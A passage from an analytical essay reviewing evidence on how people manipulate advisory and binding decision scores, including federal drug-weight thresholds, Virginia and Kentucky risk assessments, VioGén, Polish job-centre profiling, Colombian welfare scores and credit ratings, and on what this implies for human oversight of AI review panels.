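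Prosecutors seem to have adapted too. Yang's *Free at Last?* found that they responded to Booker by charging black defendants with crimes that carry binding minimum sentences. If so, they switched to a rule the judge could not refuse, rather than distorting the advisory recommendation or relying on persuading the judge to follow it. If an institution makes its AI panel advisory but keeps some other automatic test, such as a cut-off on an applicant's past income, people might similarly shift their efforts to that test.

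Other researchers read the evidence differently. Fischman and Schanzenbach, in a 2012 study quoted in a literature review from the Washington Sentencing Guidelines Commission, traced the later growth in racial disparities mainly to the "increased relevance of mandatory minimums". But minimums can become more relevant even if prosecutors behave as before. If the Guidelines require a judge to impose at least 121 months, a 120-month minimum makes no difference. If she is free to go lower and would choose 80 months, the same minimum adds 40. The review also quotes a study that found no notable racially disparate changes in charging, bargaining or fact-finding after Booker.

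These studies mostly tested for racial differences, so they could have missed an increase in prosecutors' use of binding minimums against everyone. Booker also changed the law for every federal court at once, so there is no unaffected group of courts for comparison. Prosecutors may plausibly have shifted to charges with binding minimums, but the evidence is mixed.

In *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity*, Starr and Rehavi (2013) criticize the many studies that compared defendants with the same "presumptive sentence", the sentence the Guidelines indicated, to see whether judges treated them alike. The presumptive sentence depends on charging, plea bargaining and fact-finding, so this comparison misses any unfairness at those stages. An auditor of AI panels could easily make the same mistake by checking only whether officials treat equal scores equally, which would miss any distortion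 of the scores.

### The cluster at 280 grams

In 2010 the Fair Sentencing Act raised the threshold for the ten-year minimum sentence for crack cocaine from 50 to 280 grams. Hardly any earlier cases had involved about 280 grams, so Tuttle could compare the weights that courts recorded before and after the change and look for a new cluster just above the threshold. Among 50,273 sentences from 1999 to 2015, the share of cases at 280 to 290 grams rose from 0.5 per cent before the change to 3.8 per cent after it.

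To find out who was responsible, he looked for the same cluster in records from earlier stages.

| Record | Share at 280–290 g before the change | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs that local police seized | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| Drugs that federal drug agents seized or bought | 0.10% | 0.04% |
| Prosecutors' case files that give a weight | 0.4% | 8.2% |
| Sentences | 0.5% | 3.8% |

The cluster first appears in the prosecutors' files. Its size there is uncertain because more than half of the files record no weight. If none of those cases belonged in the cluster, its share after the change would be 2.6 per cent. Police and federal agents did not start seizing such amounts more often, so the cluster must come mainly from what happened after cases reached the prosecutors.

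A prosecutor can change the weight because the law counts all the drugs a defendant is responsible for trafficking, including drugs that nobody seized. Informants can testify to past sales, and a member of a conspiracy can be held responsible for the whole group's drugs. When police arrested David Murrell, he had 168 grams of crack and about $6,000 in cash. The government first added 250 grams based on an informant's account, but the judge rejected that evidence. It then converted the cash into crack at about $47 a gram, which added 127.6 grams and brought the total to 295.6. At $54 a gram, the total would have been just under 280, so the assumed price made an important difference. Tuttle stresses that defendants in such cases may have trafficked the amounts alleged.

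Some researchers have proposed that weights might also cluster because prosecutors bargain large amounts down to the threshold. Cooper explains in *The Power of Minimum Sentencing* that reducing a weight already above the threshold has less effect on the sentence than raising one from below, which may add years. Most of Tuttle's evidence suggests that weights were raised. A fall in the share of cases between 50 and 280 grams can account for about 80 per cent of the new cluster, though the margin of error runs from about half to all of it. The cluster was also about twice as large among cases that went to trial, where no plea bargain had settled the weight.

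Defendants just below the 280-gram threshold received sentences averaging 9.6 years, and those just above it 11.4. Tuttle estimates that the threshold itself added two years or a little more. The rise in clustering was about two and a half times as large for black and Hispanic defendants as for white ones, although before 2010 the recorded weights between 60 and 280 grams had looked nearly identical across these groups.

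Most prosecutors did not cluster cases at the threshold. Among those with at least ten drug cases after 2010, about 30 per cent had an unusually high share of cases in the cluster. A single case was usually enough to put a prosecutor in that group, so Tuttle also used two methods that allow for chance, which gave estimates between 22 and 30 per cent. The habit seems to belong to the person, because prosecutors who clustered cases in one district tended to do so after moving to another. Their new colleagues then began to do it more, even after the newcomer had left. This last finding rests on small numbers, but it suggests that a technique for getting over a threshold can spread by example.

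### Better proof instead of a veto

The ten-year minimum binds a judge only after someone has found that the weight was at least 280 grams. Until 2013 the judge made that finding, based on whether it was more likely than not. Murrell's judge used this power to reject the informant's 250 grams. Because a judge who must impose the minimum may still reject the fact that triggers it, even a binding rule can leave a reason to try to persuade whoever finds the facts.

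In June 2013, the Supreme Court raised the standard of proof in *Alleyne v. United States*. Prosecutors now have to prove to a jury, beyond reasonable doubt, any fact that increases a minimum sentence, unless the defendant admits it. The cluster in the prosecutors' files shrank from 9.1 per cent of cases in 2011–2013 to 6.8 per cent in 2014–2016. Tuttle also compared cases that arrived shortly before and after the ruling with cases from the same weeks of other years. With his preferred window of 130 days on either side, the share in the cluster fell by about 15 percentage points, after rising in the months before the ruling.

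That estimate has a standard error of 9 points, so it is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant with a 60-day window. In August 2013 the attorney general also told prosecutors to avoid charging some non-violent defendants with drug weights that trigger a mandatory minimum. But Tuttle points out that more than two-thirds of the defendants in the cluster had criminal records too long to benefit from that instruction. On balance, stricter proof probably reduced the clustering while the rule stayed fully binding. A funder using an AI panel could similarly require documents for the claims that most affect the score.

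### Do weights cluster at thresholds that only advise?

If a veto makes distortion less worthwhile, weights should cluster less at the Guidelines' thresholds than at Congress's. Tuttle reports no clustering at the Guidelines' thresholds, and no shift in the weights near them when those thresholds moved in 2010.

This fits the theory but supports it only weakly, because crossing an advisory threshold also raises the sentence by less. A study quoted by Drug Policy Facts gives an extreme example of a binding threshold from the older law on possession, under which a first offender with 5.1 grams of crack faced at least five years and one with 5.0 grams faced at most one year. At 280 grams, even a judge who followed the 2014 Guidelines exactly would have added less than half as much time as the binding minimum did. A prosecutor thus had less to gain from an advisory threshold both because the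 increase was smaller and because the judge could refuse to apply it, and we can't tell from the missing cluster how much each reason mattered.

Another reason for doubt is that Tuttle's records begin in 1999, when the Guidelines still bound judges. If weights also did not cluster at the thresholds before the Guidelines became advisory, the size of the steps explains the lack of clustering better than the change to advisory status does.

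Virginia also uses an advisory threshold. In 2002 its courts began to score people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences on their risk of committing another serious crime. Stevenson and Doleac describe the process in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019). A prosecutor or probation officer fills in a worksheet and adds up points for factors such as age, employment and past convictions. If the total is below a cut-off, a ticked box on the front page recommends the defendant for "alternative punishment", which means probation or a shorter stay in jail. The judge may ignore the recommendation.

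Someone who wanted a particular result could adjust the points to get it. Stevenson and Doleac found no obvious bunching of scores on either side of the cut-off, and no sudden change there in defendants' ages, records or offences. But many of the point values are multiples of three, which makes the distribution so uneven that a small amount of cheating could go unnoticed.

There was also little to gain from manipulating the score. The *Online Appendix* (2023) to the published version estimates that landing above the cut-off added about 1.75 months to a sentence, compared with two years or more for reaching 280 grams. Several inputs, such as age and past convictions, are easy to check against records. Any of these facts could explain the lack of clustering, even if the judge's veto had no effect.

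### How much do judges rely on risk scores?

Virginia's judges diverted 44 per cent of the defendants they were advised to divert. A reliance of 0.44 would be too high, because they would have diverted some of those people anyway. To isolate the effect of the advice, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just below the cut-off, who got the recommendation, with very similar defendants just above it, who did not. Those with the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, so reliance at the cut-off was only about 0.06 for the decision to keep someone out of custody. Their sentences were also about 23 per cent shorter.

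Judges often spared young defendants despite high scores, which accounts for many of the refusals. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, more than the nine points for having been locked up five or more times as an adult, but judges tend to see youth as a reason for mercy. They may have believed the prediction but cared about something else. A manipulator can plan around predictable refusals more easily than random ones. A lawyer for a 20-year-old has less need for a low score and more reason to talk about the client's age.

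The scores moved punishment from low-risk to high-risk defendants without changing the overall imprisonment rate. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to use them less over time.

Sex offenders received a separate score. A high score allowed judges to go above the usual sentencing range, and no score came with a recommendation to go below it. Yet average sentences for rape fell by roughly a quarter after the score was introduced. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that judges felt safer being lenient when they could point to a low score if the offender later committed another crime, and several judges told them this.

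Evidence from Kentucky supports this explanation. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail decisions there from 2011 to 2013, when judges kept receiving the same risk predictions but the accompanying recommendations changed. A lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 per cent. If judges would otherwise have been lenient in half of those cases, that is a reliance of 0.15 to 0.2. Since the prediction had not changed, judges could hardly have learned anything about the defendant from the recommendation. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made a mistake less damaging to the judges themselves. A manipulated recommendation could similarly influence an official who privately doubts it but is glad to be able to cite it if the decision turns out badly.

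According to Stevenson and Doleac, earlier studies by Stevenson and by Albright found that racial disparities in Kentucky grew after pretrial scores were introduced, largely because some regions used the scores more than others. In Pennsylvania, Pruss interviewed judges and other court officials and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored a new sentencing score. The reasons were mostly organisational and had little to do with distrust of technology.

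The best-controlled evidence comes from a randomised trial in Wisconsin of the Public Safety Assessment, a score that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. Judges received the score in a random selection of cases, and it had little overall effect on their decisions. They were free to reject it in every case, so the trial can't show how people would have behaved towards a score that judges had to follow.

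### Are the overrides any good?

A judge's veto protects best against distorted advice if the judge uses it on the right cases. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested whether bail judges do so. Nobody learns how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, so they developed methods to estimate accuracy from partly observed outcomes. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of them did worse than it would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant private information and to overreact less to dramatic events.

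A judge who overrides scores at random makes distorting them less useful, but she reverses honest recommendations as often as distorted ones. If she has good private information, she reverses mainly the wrong ones. This fits the earlier theoretical result that someone with a veto needs independent evidence, although the algorithm's errors here did not come from deliberate manipulation.

Outside pressure can also make judges' reliance on recommendations change from one month to the next. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), the same economists found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Someone who can stir up public anger may therefore be able to make a judge follow a recommendation without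 altering it or speaking to her.

### Ways round the score

Most of this research examines how judges used the scores, so it offers little evidence about who might have distorted the inputs. Virginia's records hint at another tactic, which is to bypass the score by negotiating the sentence. Only about 70 per cent of the defendants who appeared eligible for the nonviolent score received one. Imprecise data explain part of the gap, but officials at the state's sentencing commission told Stevenson and Doleac that courts were less likely to calculate a score when the prosecutor had already negotiated a specific sentence. Parties who have agreed on a sentence have little reason to use the score, and the great majority of felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas. A judge can reject such an agreement but must then hand the case to another judge.

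Esthappan (2024) interviewed judges in four large criminal courts for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* and found that they, too, used risk scores strategically.

Sentencing hearings consist largely of attempts to persuade the judge. In Murrell's case, the prosecutor built up the drug weight and also argued for a longer sentence on the ground that Murrell had been dishonest at earlier hearings. The defence hears such arguments and can answer them, a protection that most institutions lack. When a grant applicant telephones an official about an AI panel's score, for example, no opponent hears the applicant's argument or can answer it.

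AI panels also differ from these scores in their inputs. Virginia's worksheet adds up a few facts, many of which a clerk can look up. A panel of language models reads pages the applicant wrote, and the applicant can test different versions on a similar model before submitting one. This probably makes a panel's input easier to distort. Low reliance on Virginia's score left little reason to tamper with it, but equally low reliance may not be enough to protect a panel.

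## How often do reviewers use their veto, and when does the law treat advice as a decision?

Virginia's judges rejected more than half of the recommendations to divert a defendant. Officials who review scores in job centres and police stations usually reject them far less often. An unused veto can still deter manipulation, as it does in Mylovanov's model, but only if people expect the official to reject a recommendation when she should. Applicants and suppliers base that expectation on how officials behave.

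### Override rates from under 1 to nearly 40 per cent

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a 24-question computer interview to sort unemployed people into three "profiles", which determined what help they could get. The software filled in eight answers from existing records and a counsellor chose the other sixteen. The counsellor could then change the profile the software recommended. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counsellors changed only 0.58 per cent of profiles, though 49.3 per cent of counsellors had changed at least one. A later estimate was under 4 per cent. About a third of the unemployed were assigned the third profile, which excluded them from most programmes, and they could not appeal.

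Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will again attack a woman who has reported him. It assigns one of five risk levels, from "not appreciated" to "extreme", which determines how much police protection she gets. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) cites a 2014 study in which police left the level unchanged 95 per cent of the time. Officials gave about the same figure in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. Both figures describe an older version of VioGén, since the Spanish Interior Ministry's *Datos Estadísticos Sistema VioGén* (2025) refers to a new protocol, VioGén-2. Prison staff in Catalonia also seem to agree with RisCanvi, an algorithm that estimates the risk of reoffending, in the great majority of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's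 *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*.

Reviewers elsewhere disagree much more. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-welfare hotline see a risk score from 1 to 20 when they decide whether to investigate a family. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that the workers disagreed with the score about a third of the time. La Caixa's reviewers overruled more than a third of the flags in 2025.

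| System | Recommendations that reviewers changed or went against | What disagreeing involved |
|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | 0.58% | Written reasons, which the software recorded |
| VioGén, older version | About 5% | Evidence that the questionnaire had missed |
| Allegheny County | About a third | A supervisor's approval, for the highest scores |
| La Caixa, flagged proposals only | 38% | A reasonable doubt from one of two reviewers |

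These rates are not strictly comparable, since la Caixa's covers only unfavourable recommendations. But the differences are large, and la Caixa made it unusually easy to disagree. Its reviewers had a short list to read, and wrongly doubting a flag led only to another peer review.

### What a low override rate leaves open

A low override rate can mean that reviewers accept everything, or that the recommendations are usually right. Suppose a panel makes 1,000 recommendations and applicants have distorted ten of them. One reviewer overrides exactly those ten, so her override rate is 1 per cent. Another overrides 50 at random, so his rate is 5 per cent, but he has only a 5 per cent chance of catching each distorted recommendation. In the earlier example, an applicant could make a profit of €30,000 by distorting a binding recommendation. With the first reviewer, the applicant would lose the €10,000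 spent on the attempt, while with the second, the applicant could still expect a profit of €28,000. Deterrence depends on how likely the reviewer is to reject a distorted recommendation, which the overall override rate doesn't measure.

VioGén shows how few changes a good reviewer might need to make. Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, reanalyses a study of 407 cases. The system had found no appreciable risk in 211 of them, and three of those women reported new violence within three months. Officers could raise a risk level but not lower it, so an officer with perfect foresight who was concerned only with women wrongly classed as safe would have changed three of the 407 levels, or 0.7 per cent. An officer who changed 5 per cent of the levels, or about 20, could still have missed all three women.

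Counting killings also doesn't show how often officers had evidence that should have made them raise the risk level. Alarmingly, the Times found that 55 of 98 women whose killings a judicial review had examined had been at the two lowest levels. But Martínez Garay warns that such killings are too rare for any system to predict them all, and that trying to do so produces many false alarms.

A better test is whether reviewers follow recommendations known to be wrong. A software fault in Allegheny County made this test possible by showing some workers miscalculated scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared those scores with the correct ones in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

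The Allegheny result is good evidence that people can catch mistakes in real work. But the fault corrupted only the score, so the workers could check it against the caller's account and the family's records, which were unaffected. The result therefore probably applies better to someone who tampers with an AI panel's votes than to an applicant who writes a misleading proposal, because the reviewer reads that proposal too.

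### Why officials go along

Some officials have little time to question a recommendation. In 2014, the average Polish counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people. In 2015, 69 per cent of the interviews lasted four minutes or less, leaving at most 15 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer. Eticas cites a suggestion that Spanish officers question VioGén less when their workload rises.

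Others may trust the machine too much, relying on it even when better evidence is available. Psychologists call this automation bias. In a simulated flying task, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) found that people with a very reliable but imperfect aid missed problems it failed to point out. They also followed its wrong advice when accurate instruments contradicted it.

An official may also follow advice she doesn't believe, because she will get into trouble if she rejects it and is wrong. The Polish software displayed a warning that it recorded every change of profile, and the ministry could check the reasons. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this pressure in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, where a recommendation gives the decision-maker information but also adds a penalty if she goes against it and makes a mistake.

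Suppose an official is deciding whether to fund a project. Rejecting a good project costs her L, funding a bad one costs her F, and making either mistake against the panel's advice costs her an extra D. Without a recommendation, she funds the project if its chance of being bad is no more than L / (L + F). If the panel recommends rejection, that limit falls to

L / (L + F + D),

and if it recommends funding, the limit rises to

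(L + D) / (L + F + D).

If all three costs are equal, the limit is one half without advice, one third when the panel recommends rejection and two thirds when it recommends funding. So she follows the panel's recommendation whenever she puts the chance of a bad project between one third and two thirds.

This happens even if the recommendation is worthless and she knows it. If her own estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the recommendation decides D / (L + F + D) of her cases, so reliance is 0.33. The applicant in the earlier example then still makes about €3,300 by distorting the recommendation. Quadrupling the penalty raises reliance to 0.67 and the profit to about €16,700.

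In practice the penalty will probably be lopsided. If an official funds a project against advice and it fails, everyone can see her mistake, but nobody learns how a rejected project would have turned out. If the extra penalty applies only when she wrongly funds a project, the limits are one third and one half, reliance is 0.17, and distortion is no longer worthwhile at these stakes. The model also implies that an official who fears blame makes less use of her own knowledge, which is what makes her veto valuable. Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky suggests that officials do face this kind of pressure.

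### Overrides that leave no record

Polish counsellors could also disagree by choosing different answers on the questionnaire. It listed 22 reasons why someone might find it hard to take a job, but homelessness was not one of them. Some counsellors picked the nearest answer, such as "too much competition". Others made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the automatic score. A later study, *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), found in interviews that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it, and that some worked around it without openly correcting it.

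The official override rate therefore understates both counsellors' influence and the scope for persuading them. An unemployed person who convinced a counsellor that he was willing to move house could get the counsellor to enter a different answer, which could distort the recommendation without any override.

VioGén works similarly. Its initial form has 35 risk indicators, and the officer's main source is usually the woman herself. Two police officers told Martínez Garay and her colleagues that almost every indicator requires some judgment, such as whether a man's jealousy is excessive. Officers could only raise the risk level after the system calculated it, so a man who wanted a lower level had to influence those judgments beforehand.

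The same could happen with an AI panel if an official summarises each application for the models or chooses which documents they receive. The official might then control many of the results without ever using the veto.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), the most prominent critique of such arrangements, examines 41 of these policies. Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. He also argues that the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility when it goes wrong. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and get public approval before it starts.

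Applied to manipulation, his argument implies that a weak veto may be worse than none, because applicants could face a panel that is easier to fool and a reviewer who rarely intervenes.

Recent evidence from Spain partly supports him. Martínez Garay finds that RisCanvi is fairly good at identifying prisoners at low risk of violent reoffending but much weaker at identifying those at high risk. Prosecutors tend to treat medium and high ratings as very important without allowing for this weakness. *El Estado algorítmico*, which draws on both VioGén and RisCanvi, goes further and concludes that the human oversight required by EU law is ineffective in practice. It relies on legal sources, technical assessments and official documents, so it adds more to the argument than to the measurements behind it.

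*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence on the other side. It examines student advising at Georgia State University, where software alerted specially trained advisers to students at risk and the advisers decided what to do. Over four years, the advisers held 5,269 meetings and recorded which of 20 kinds of help they gave, such as correcting a timetable or suggesting career counselling.

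The researchers tested whether the advisers used information that an algorithm would not have had. They compared students who looked alike in the university's data and checked whether the help each student received was related to later grades or staying enrolled. If it was, the advisers had probably noticed something missing from the data. Five kinds of help, which made up about two-thirds of everything the advisers did, showed this relationship. The advisers' notes mentioned money problems, career goals and personal circumstances.

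Passing the test doesn't prove that an adviser has expertise. Schechtman and colleagues show that records like these aren't enough to establish that an adviser chose the right help for the right student. They also lacked the software's past risk predictions, so they couldn't check whether advisers corrected its mistakes. Students with these advisers graduated more often, but Georgia State was the only one of the 11 institutions in the wider trial with significant benefits.

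This evidence fits a narrower version of Green's argument. The Georgia State advisers met students repeatedly and could ask them questions, whereas most Polish counsellors had only four minutes and a form. The students also had little reason to mislead advisers who were trying to help them. An official who sees only an AI panel's score and an application written to impress is unlikely to have the same success.

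### When the law counts advice as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it significantly affects them. Exceptions exist for some contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. An organisation can also avoid being covered by the article by having a person make the final decision.

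Regulators don't accept every human reviewer as meaningful involvement. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), from the Dutch data protection authority, repeats European guidance that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and that oversight must be more than a token gesture. It also acknowledges that nobody has yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful.

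The EU's Court of Justice held in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21) that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score. SCHUFA refused to explain in detail, arguing that it only supplied information and the bank made the decision. The court reasoned that if calculating the score did not count as a decision, people would have no effective protection, because the bank would not know how the score worked and the agency would not have to explain it.

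The court based its judgment on how much the lender relied on the score, and gave little weight to who formally decided. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, it looked at real authority. But it set no threshold for reliance, and a lender can treat low scores as decisive without doing the same for high ones. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal. Suppose a bank refuses everyone with a low score and lends to 60 per cent of the rest. A low score is then effectively binding, but reliance is only 0.6.

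The court's test also doesn't require proof that the bank's staff were careless. If a score is accurate and staff agree with it for good reasons, the pattern of decisions may look much the same as if they had approved it blindly. An organisation that wants to prove its independence might therefore be tempted to reverse a few unimportant recommendations, which would raise its override rate without making the important ones harder to manipulate.

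Other laws still give organisations a reason to call a system advisory. A 2015 Spanish law requires public bodies to have automated administrative acts supervised and audited, but Eticas points out that it covers only acts in which no human takes part. It doesn't cover VioGén because an officer confirms each risk level, even though officers hardly ever changed one.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 draws similar distinctions. It lists "high-risk" uses, including some in policing, credit, employment and public benefits, and sets stricter requirements for suppliers of systems with those uses. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. A system can qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, checks past decisions for unusual patterns, or does only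 preparatory work for an assessment. The supplier decides whether its system qualifies, but it must document its reasons and, under the Act as adopted, register the system.

A supplier can therefore save money by describing its product as preparation for a human decision. The Act limits this by treating any listed system that profiles individuals as high-risk, so software like Poland's, which scored unemployed people, could not use the exemption. Some older tools may fall outside the Act altogether. Martínez Garay argues that neither VioGén nor RisCanvi, as they stood, met the Act's definition of AI. Research grants aren't on the high-risk list, so these rules probably don't cover a panel like la Caixa's either.

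For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the AI Act requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. This gives them a usable veto, but the article doesn't require them to use it well. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that organisations should also have to keep assessing whether human control works, because without this assessment, human control could make matters worse for the people affected.

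Under the Act, Articles 6(3) and 14 were to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these rules to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

### Do courts make officials think, or write?

People can also challenge an official's decision in court. In 2013, Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser offences. When sentencing him to six years in prison, the judge mentioned his high-risk score from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. Loomis appealed, partly because the tool's maker kept its formula secret and he couldn't check the score.

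The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016), but it limited how judges may use risk scores like those from COMPAS. A score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and a judge who considers one must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The court also required reports containing these scores to warn judges about the scores' weaknesses. The sentencing judge had said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted this.

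A judge can easily give such an assurance, but it is very hard for anyone to test. Almost every criminal file contains something else that could justify a long sentence, so a judge who relied heavily on the score could still comply. The ruling guarantees only that judges will write down other reasons, though it may encourage some to think again.

A score can also give a court a ready-made argument for its ruling. Spanish prisons use a ten-factor table, commissioned in 1993, to help decide which prisoners may have temporary leave. Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025) found that more than 200 court rulings cited the table in 2024. It also reports that the table rates foreign prisoners without local ties as high risk even if they have no other risk factors. The citations don't prove that the judges would have decided differently without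 the table.

Courts can look at what officials did as well as what they wrote. The legal scholar del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a case in which a woman reported her husband to Spain's Civil Guard and asked for a protection order. VioGén rated her risk as low. The officers made no further enquiries and recorded it as "not appreciated", the lowest level. In September 2020, a national court held the Interior Ministry liable for failing to protect her adequately.

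These officers departed from the algorithm's recommendation, but they had no better evidence. Other officers might respond to a ruling like this by investigating more thoroughly, or by never going below the recommended level. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the second response amounts to a larger penalty for disagreeing, which increases reliance on the recommendation and the incentive to distort it.

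The response officials choose probably depends on what the review examines. In a follow-up experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick put students in a simulated cockpit and told some of them that they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Those students made fewer errors of automation bias, though their task was very different from a government official's. Polish counsellors, by contrast, had to explain a profile only if they changed it, so agreeing with the computer was the easiest way to avoid questions.

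## Do outsiders still try to game advice that nobody has to follow?

An applicant rarely knows how often a particular official overrules her advisers. He knows roughly what approval is worth to him and how hard it would be to fake a better score, but he has to guess how much the score will count. If manipulation depends on the stakes and on how much officials rely on the advice, we would expect applicants to game advisory systems too when the prize is large or gaming is easy, and to leave some binding systems alone.

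### Colombia's cut-off at 47

In the 1990s Colombia began scoring families from 0 (poorest) to 100. Interviewers recorded each family's housing, utilities, education and household make-up, and a computer program turned the answers into a score. In towns and cities, families with a score of 47 or below qualified for subsidised health insurance.

Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that scores suddenly began to pile up just below the cut-off in 1998, shortly after the central government had given local officials the formula. The cut-off had existed before then without a pile-up, so a binding rule wasn't enough by itself, and somebody also had to know which answers would get a family below the cut-off.

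Before 1998, local politicians seem to have courted voters by arranging interviews. Many people believed an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews jumped before local elections. Once people understood that they needed a low score, the effort shifted to changing scores.

An earlier draft, Camacho and Conover (2010), describes how this was done. The records cover about 18 million people. When the researchers recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most of them matched, which suggests that the cheats had usually changed the answers and the program had calculated the scores from those. The researchers also looked for families in the same municipality and month whose answers were almost identical, and flagged about 415,000 people. Of these, 97 per cent had scores below 47, compared with about half of the people in a national survey. One municipality recorded interviews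 with some 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, and all of them scored 31.

Families could cheat too, and some reportedly hid possessions or borrowed children for the interview. But the 45,000 records all listed the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry worker, which suggests that somebody in the local administration organised the fraud.

Camacho and Conover explain this with a model in which a politician weighs extra votes against the risk of getting caught. If the value of holding office doubles, or the expected penalty for cheating halves, he lowers twice as many scores. The data fit this reasonably well. The jump at 47 was modestly larger where the previous mayoral election had been closer. A winning margin 18 percentage points narrower went with a jump about a fifth of a standard deviation larger. There were also signs of less cheating where more community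 organisations and newspaper readers could monitor politicians. The researchers found no jump in national household surveys, where nobody gained anything from a low score.

The risk of gaming does not justify keeping everything about a formula secret. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) warns that decision-makers can use the fear of gaming as an excuse to hide biased or careless systems, and recommends disclosing different information to different audiences. Colombia's experience is compatible with that recommendation. The government gave the formula to the administrations that ran the interviews and entered the data. Publishing how often the score misclassified people would have helped the public judge it without helping anyone fake an interview.

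### One credit rating, two readers

A credit rating is a rating company's opinion of how likely a borrower is to default, on a scale that runs down from AAA in steps called notches. Investors can ignore it, but regulators often build ratings into their rules, where the opinion takes effect automatically.

In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission began basing brokers' capital requirements on the ratings of the bonds they held, and it accepted ratings only from selected agencies. In *Did Government Regulations Lower Credit Rating Quality?*, Behr, Kisgen and Taillard (2014) compared firms that Moody's had rated before the change with firms that received the same rating in the three and a half years after it, and found that the later group was more likely to default. According to the published version, *Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?*, firms first rated Baa,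 the lowest investment-grade category, were 19 per cent more likely to fall below investment grade if they were rated after the change rather than before it.

We can't tell from that result how much the regulatory use of ratings mattered, because the same rules also protected the selected agencies from new competitors. An agency with guaranteed customers might become careless even if no regulation used its ratings.

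In 2002, regulators reduced the capital requirements for highly rated bonds backed by commercial mortgages, which shows more clearly what regulatory use of a rating is worth. *CMBS Subordination, Ratings Inflation and Regulatory-Capital Arbitrage* (2013) reports that the extra yield investors demanded on AA and AAA mortgage bonds, compared with corporate bonds, then fell significantly. It did not fall comparably for lower-rated mortgage bonds, whose capital rules had not changed in this way. By making a high rating more valuable, the rule change also increased the incentive to seek an undeserved one.

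*Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026) comes closest to isolating how people respond to that temptation. American life insurers must hold capital against their bonds, and the amount depends on the bonds' ratings. Until 2021 the rules grouped ratings into six broad categories, and BB+ and BB− bonds both required capital of 4.46 per cent of their value. A new system with 20 categories cut the requirement to 3.15 per cent for BB+ and raised it to 6.02 per cent for BB−. Getting $100 million of BB− bonds re-rated as BB+ would therefore free almost $2.9 million of an insurer's capital under the new system, when it would have freed none under the old one.

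Insurers knew the new charges from 2017. Some stood to lose much more than others, depending on which bonds they already owned, so Drexler and Polacek could compare their behaviour. Among large insurers, those facing the biggest increases bought more bonds with private letter ratings, which the agency discloses only to whoever pays for them. The difference appeared as early as 2018 and peaked in 2021. A desire for confidentiality alone, the reason users of these ratings give, should not have made the reform's winners and losers respond so differently.

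The private ratings also seem to have been too generous. Privately rated bonds paid 1.26 percentage points more interest than comparable publicly rated bonds with the same rating, a gap equivalent to about three notches. Part of that gap compensated investors for holding bonds that are hard to sell. Defaults suggest that the private ratings were about one notch too high overall and three notches too high among investment-grade bonds, but these estimates are rough because only 64 of the privately rated issues defaulted.

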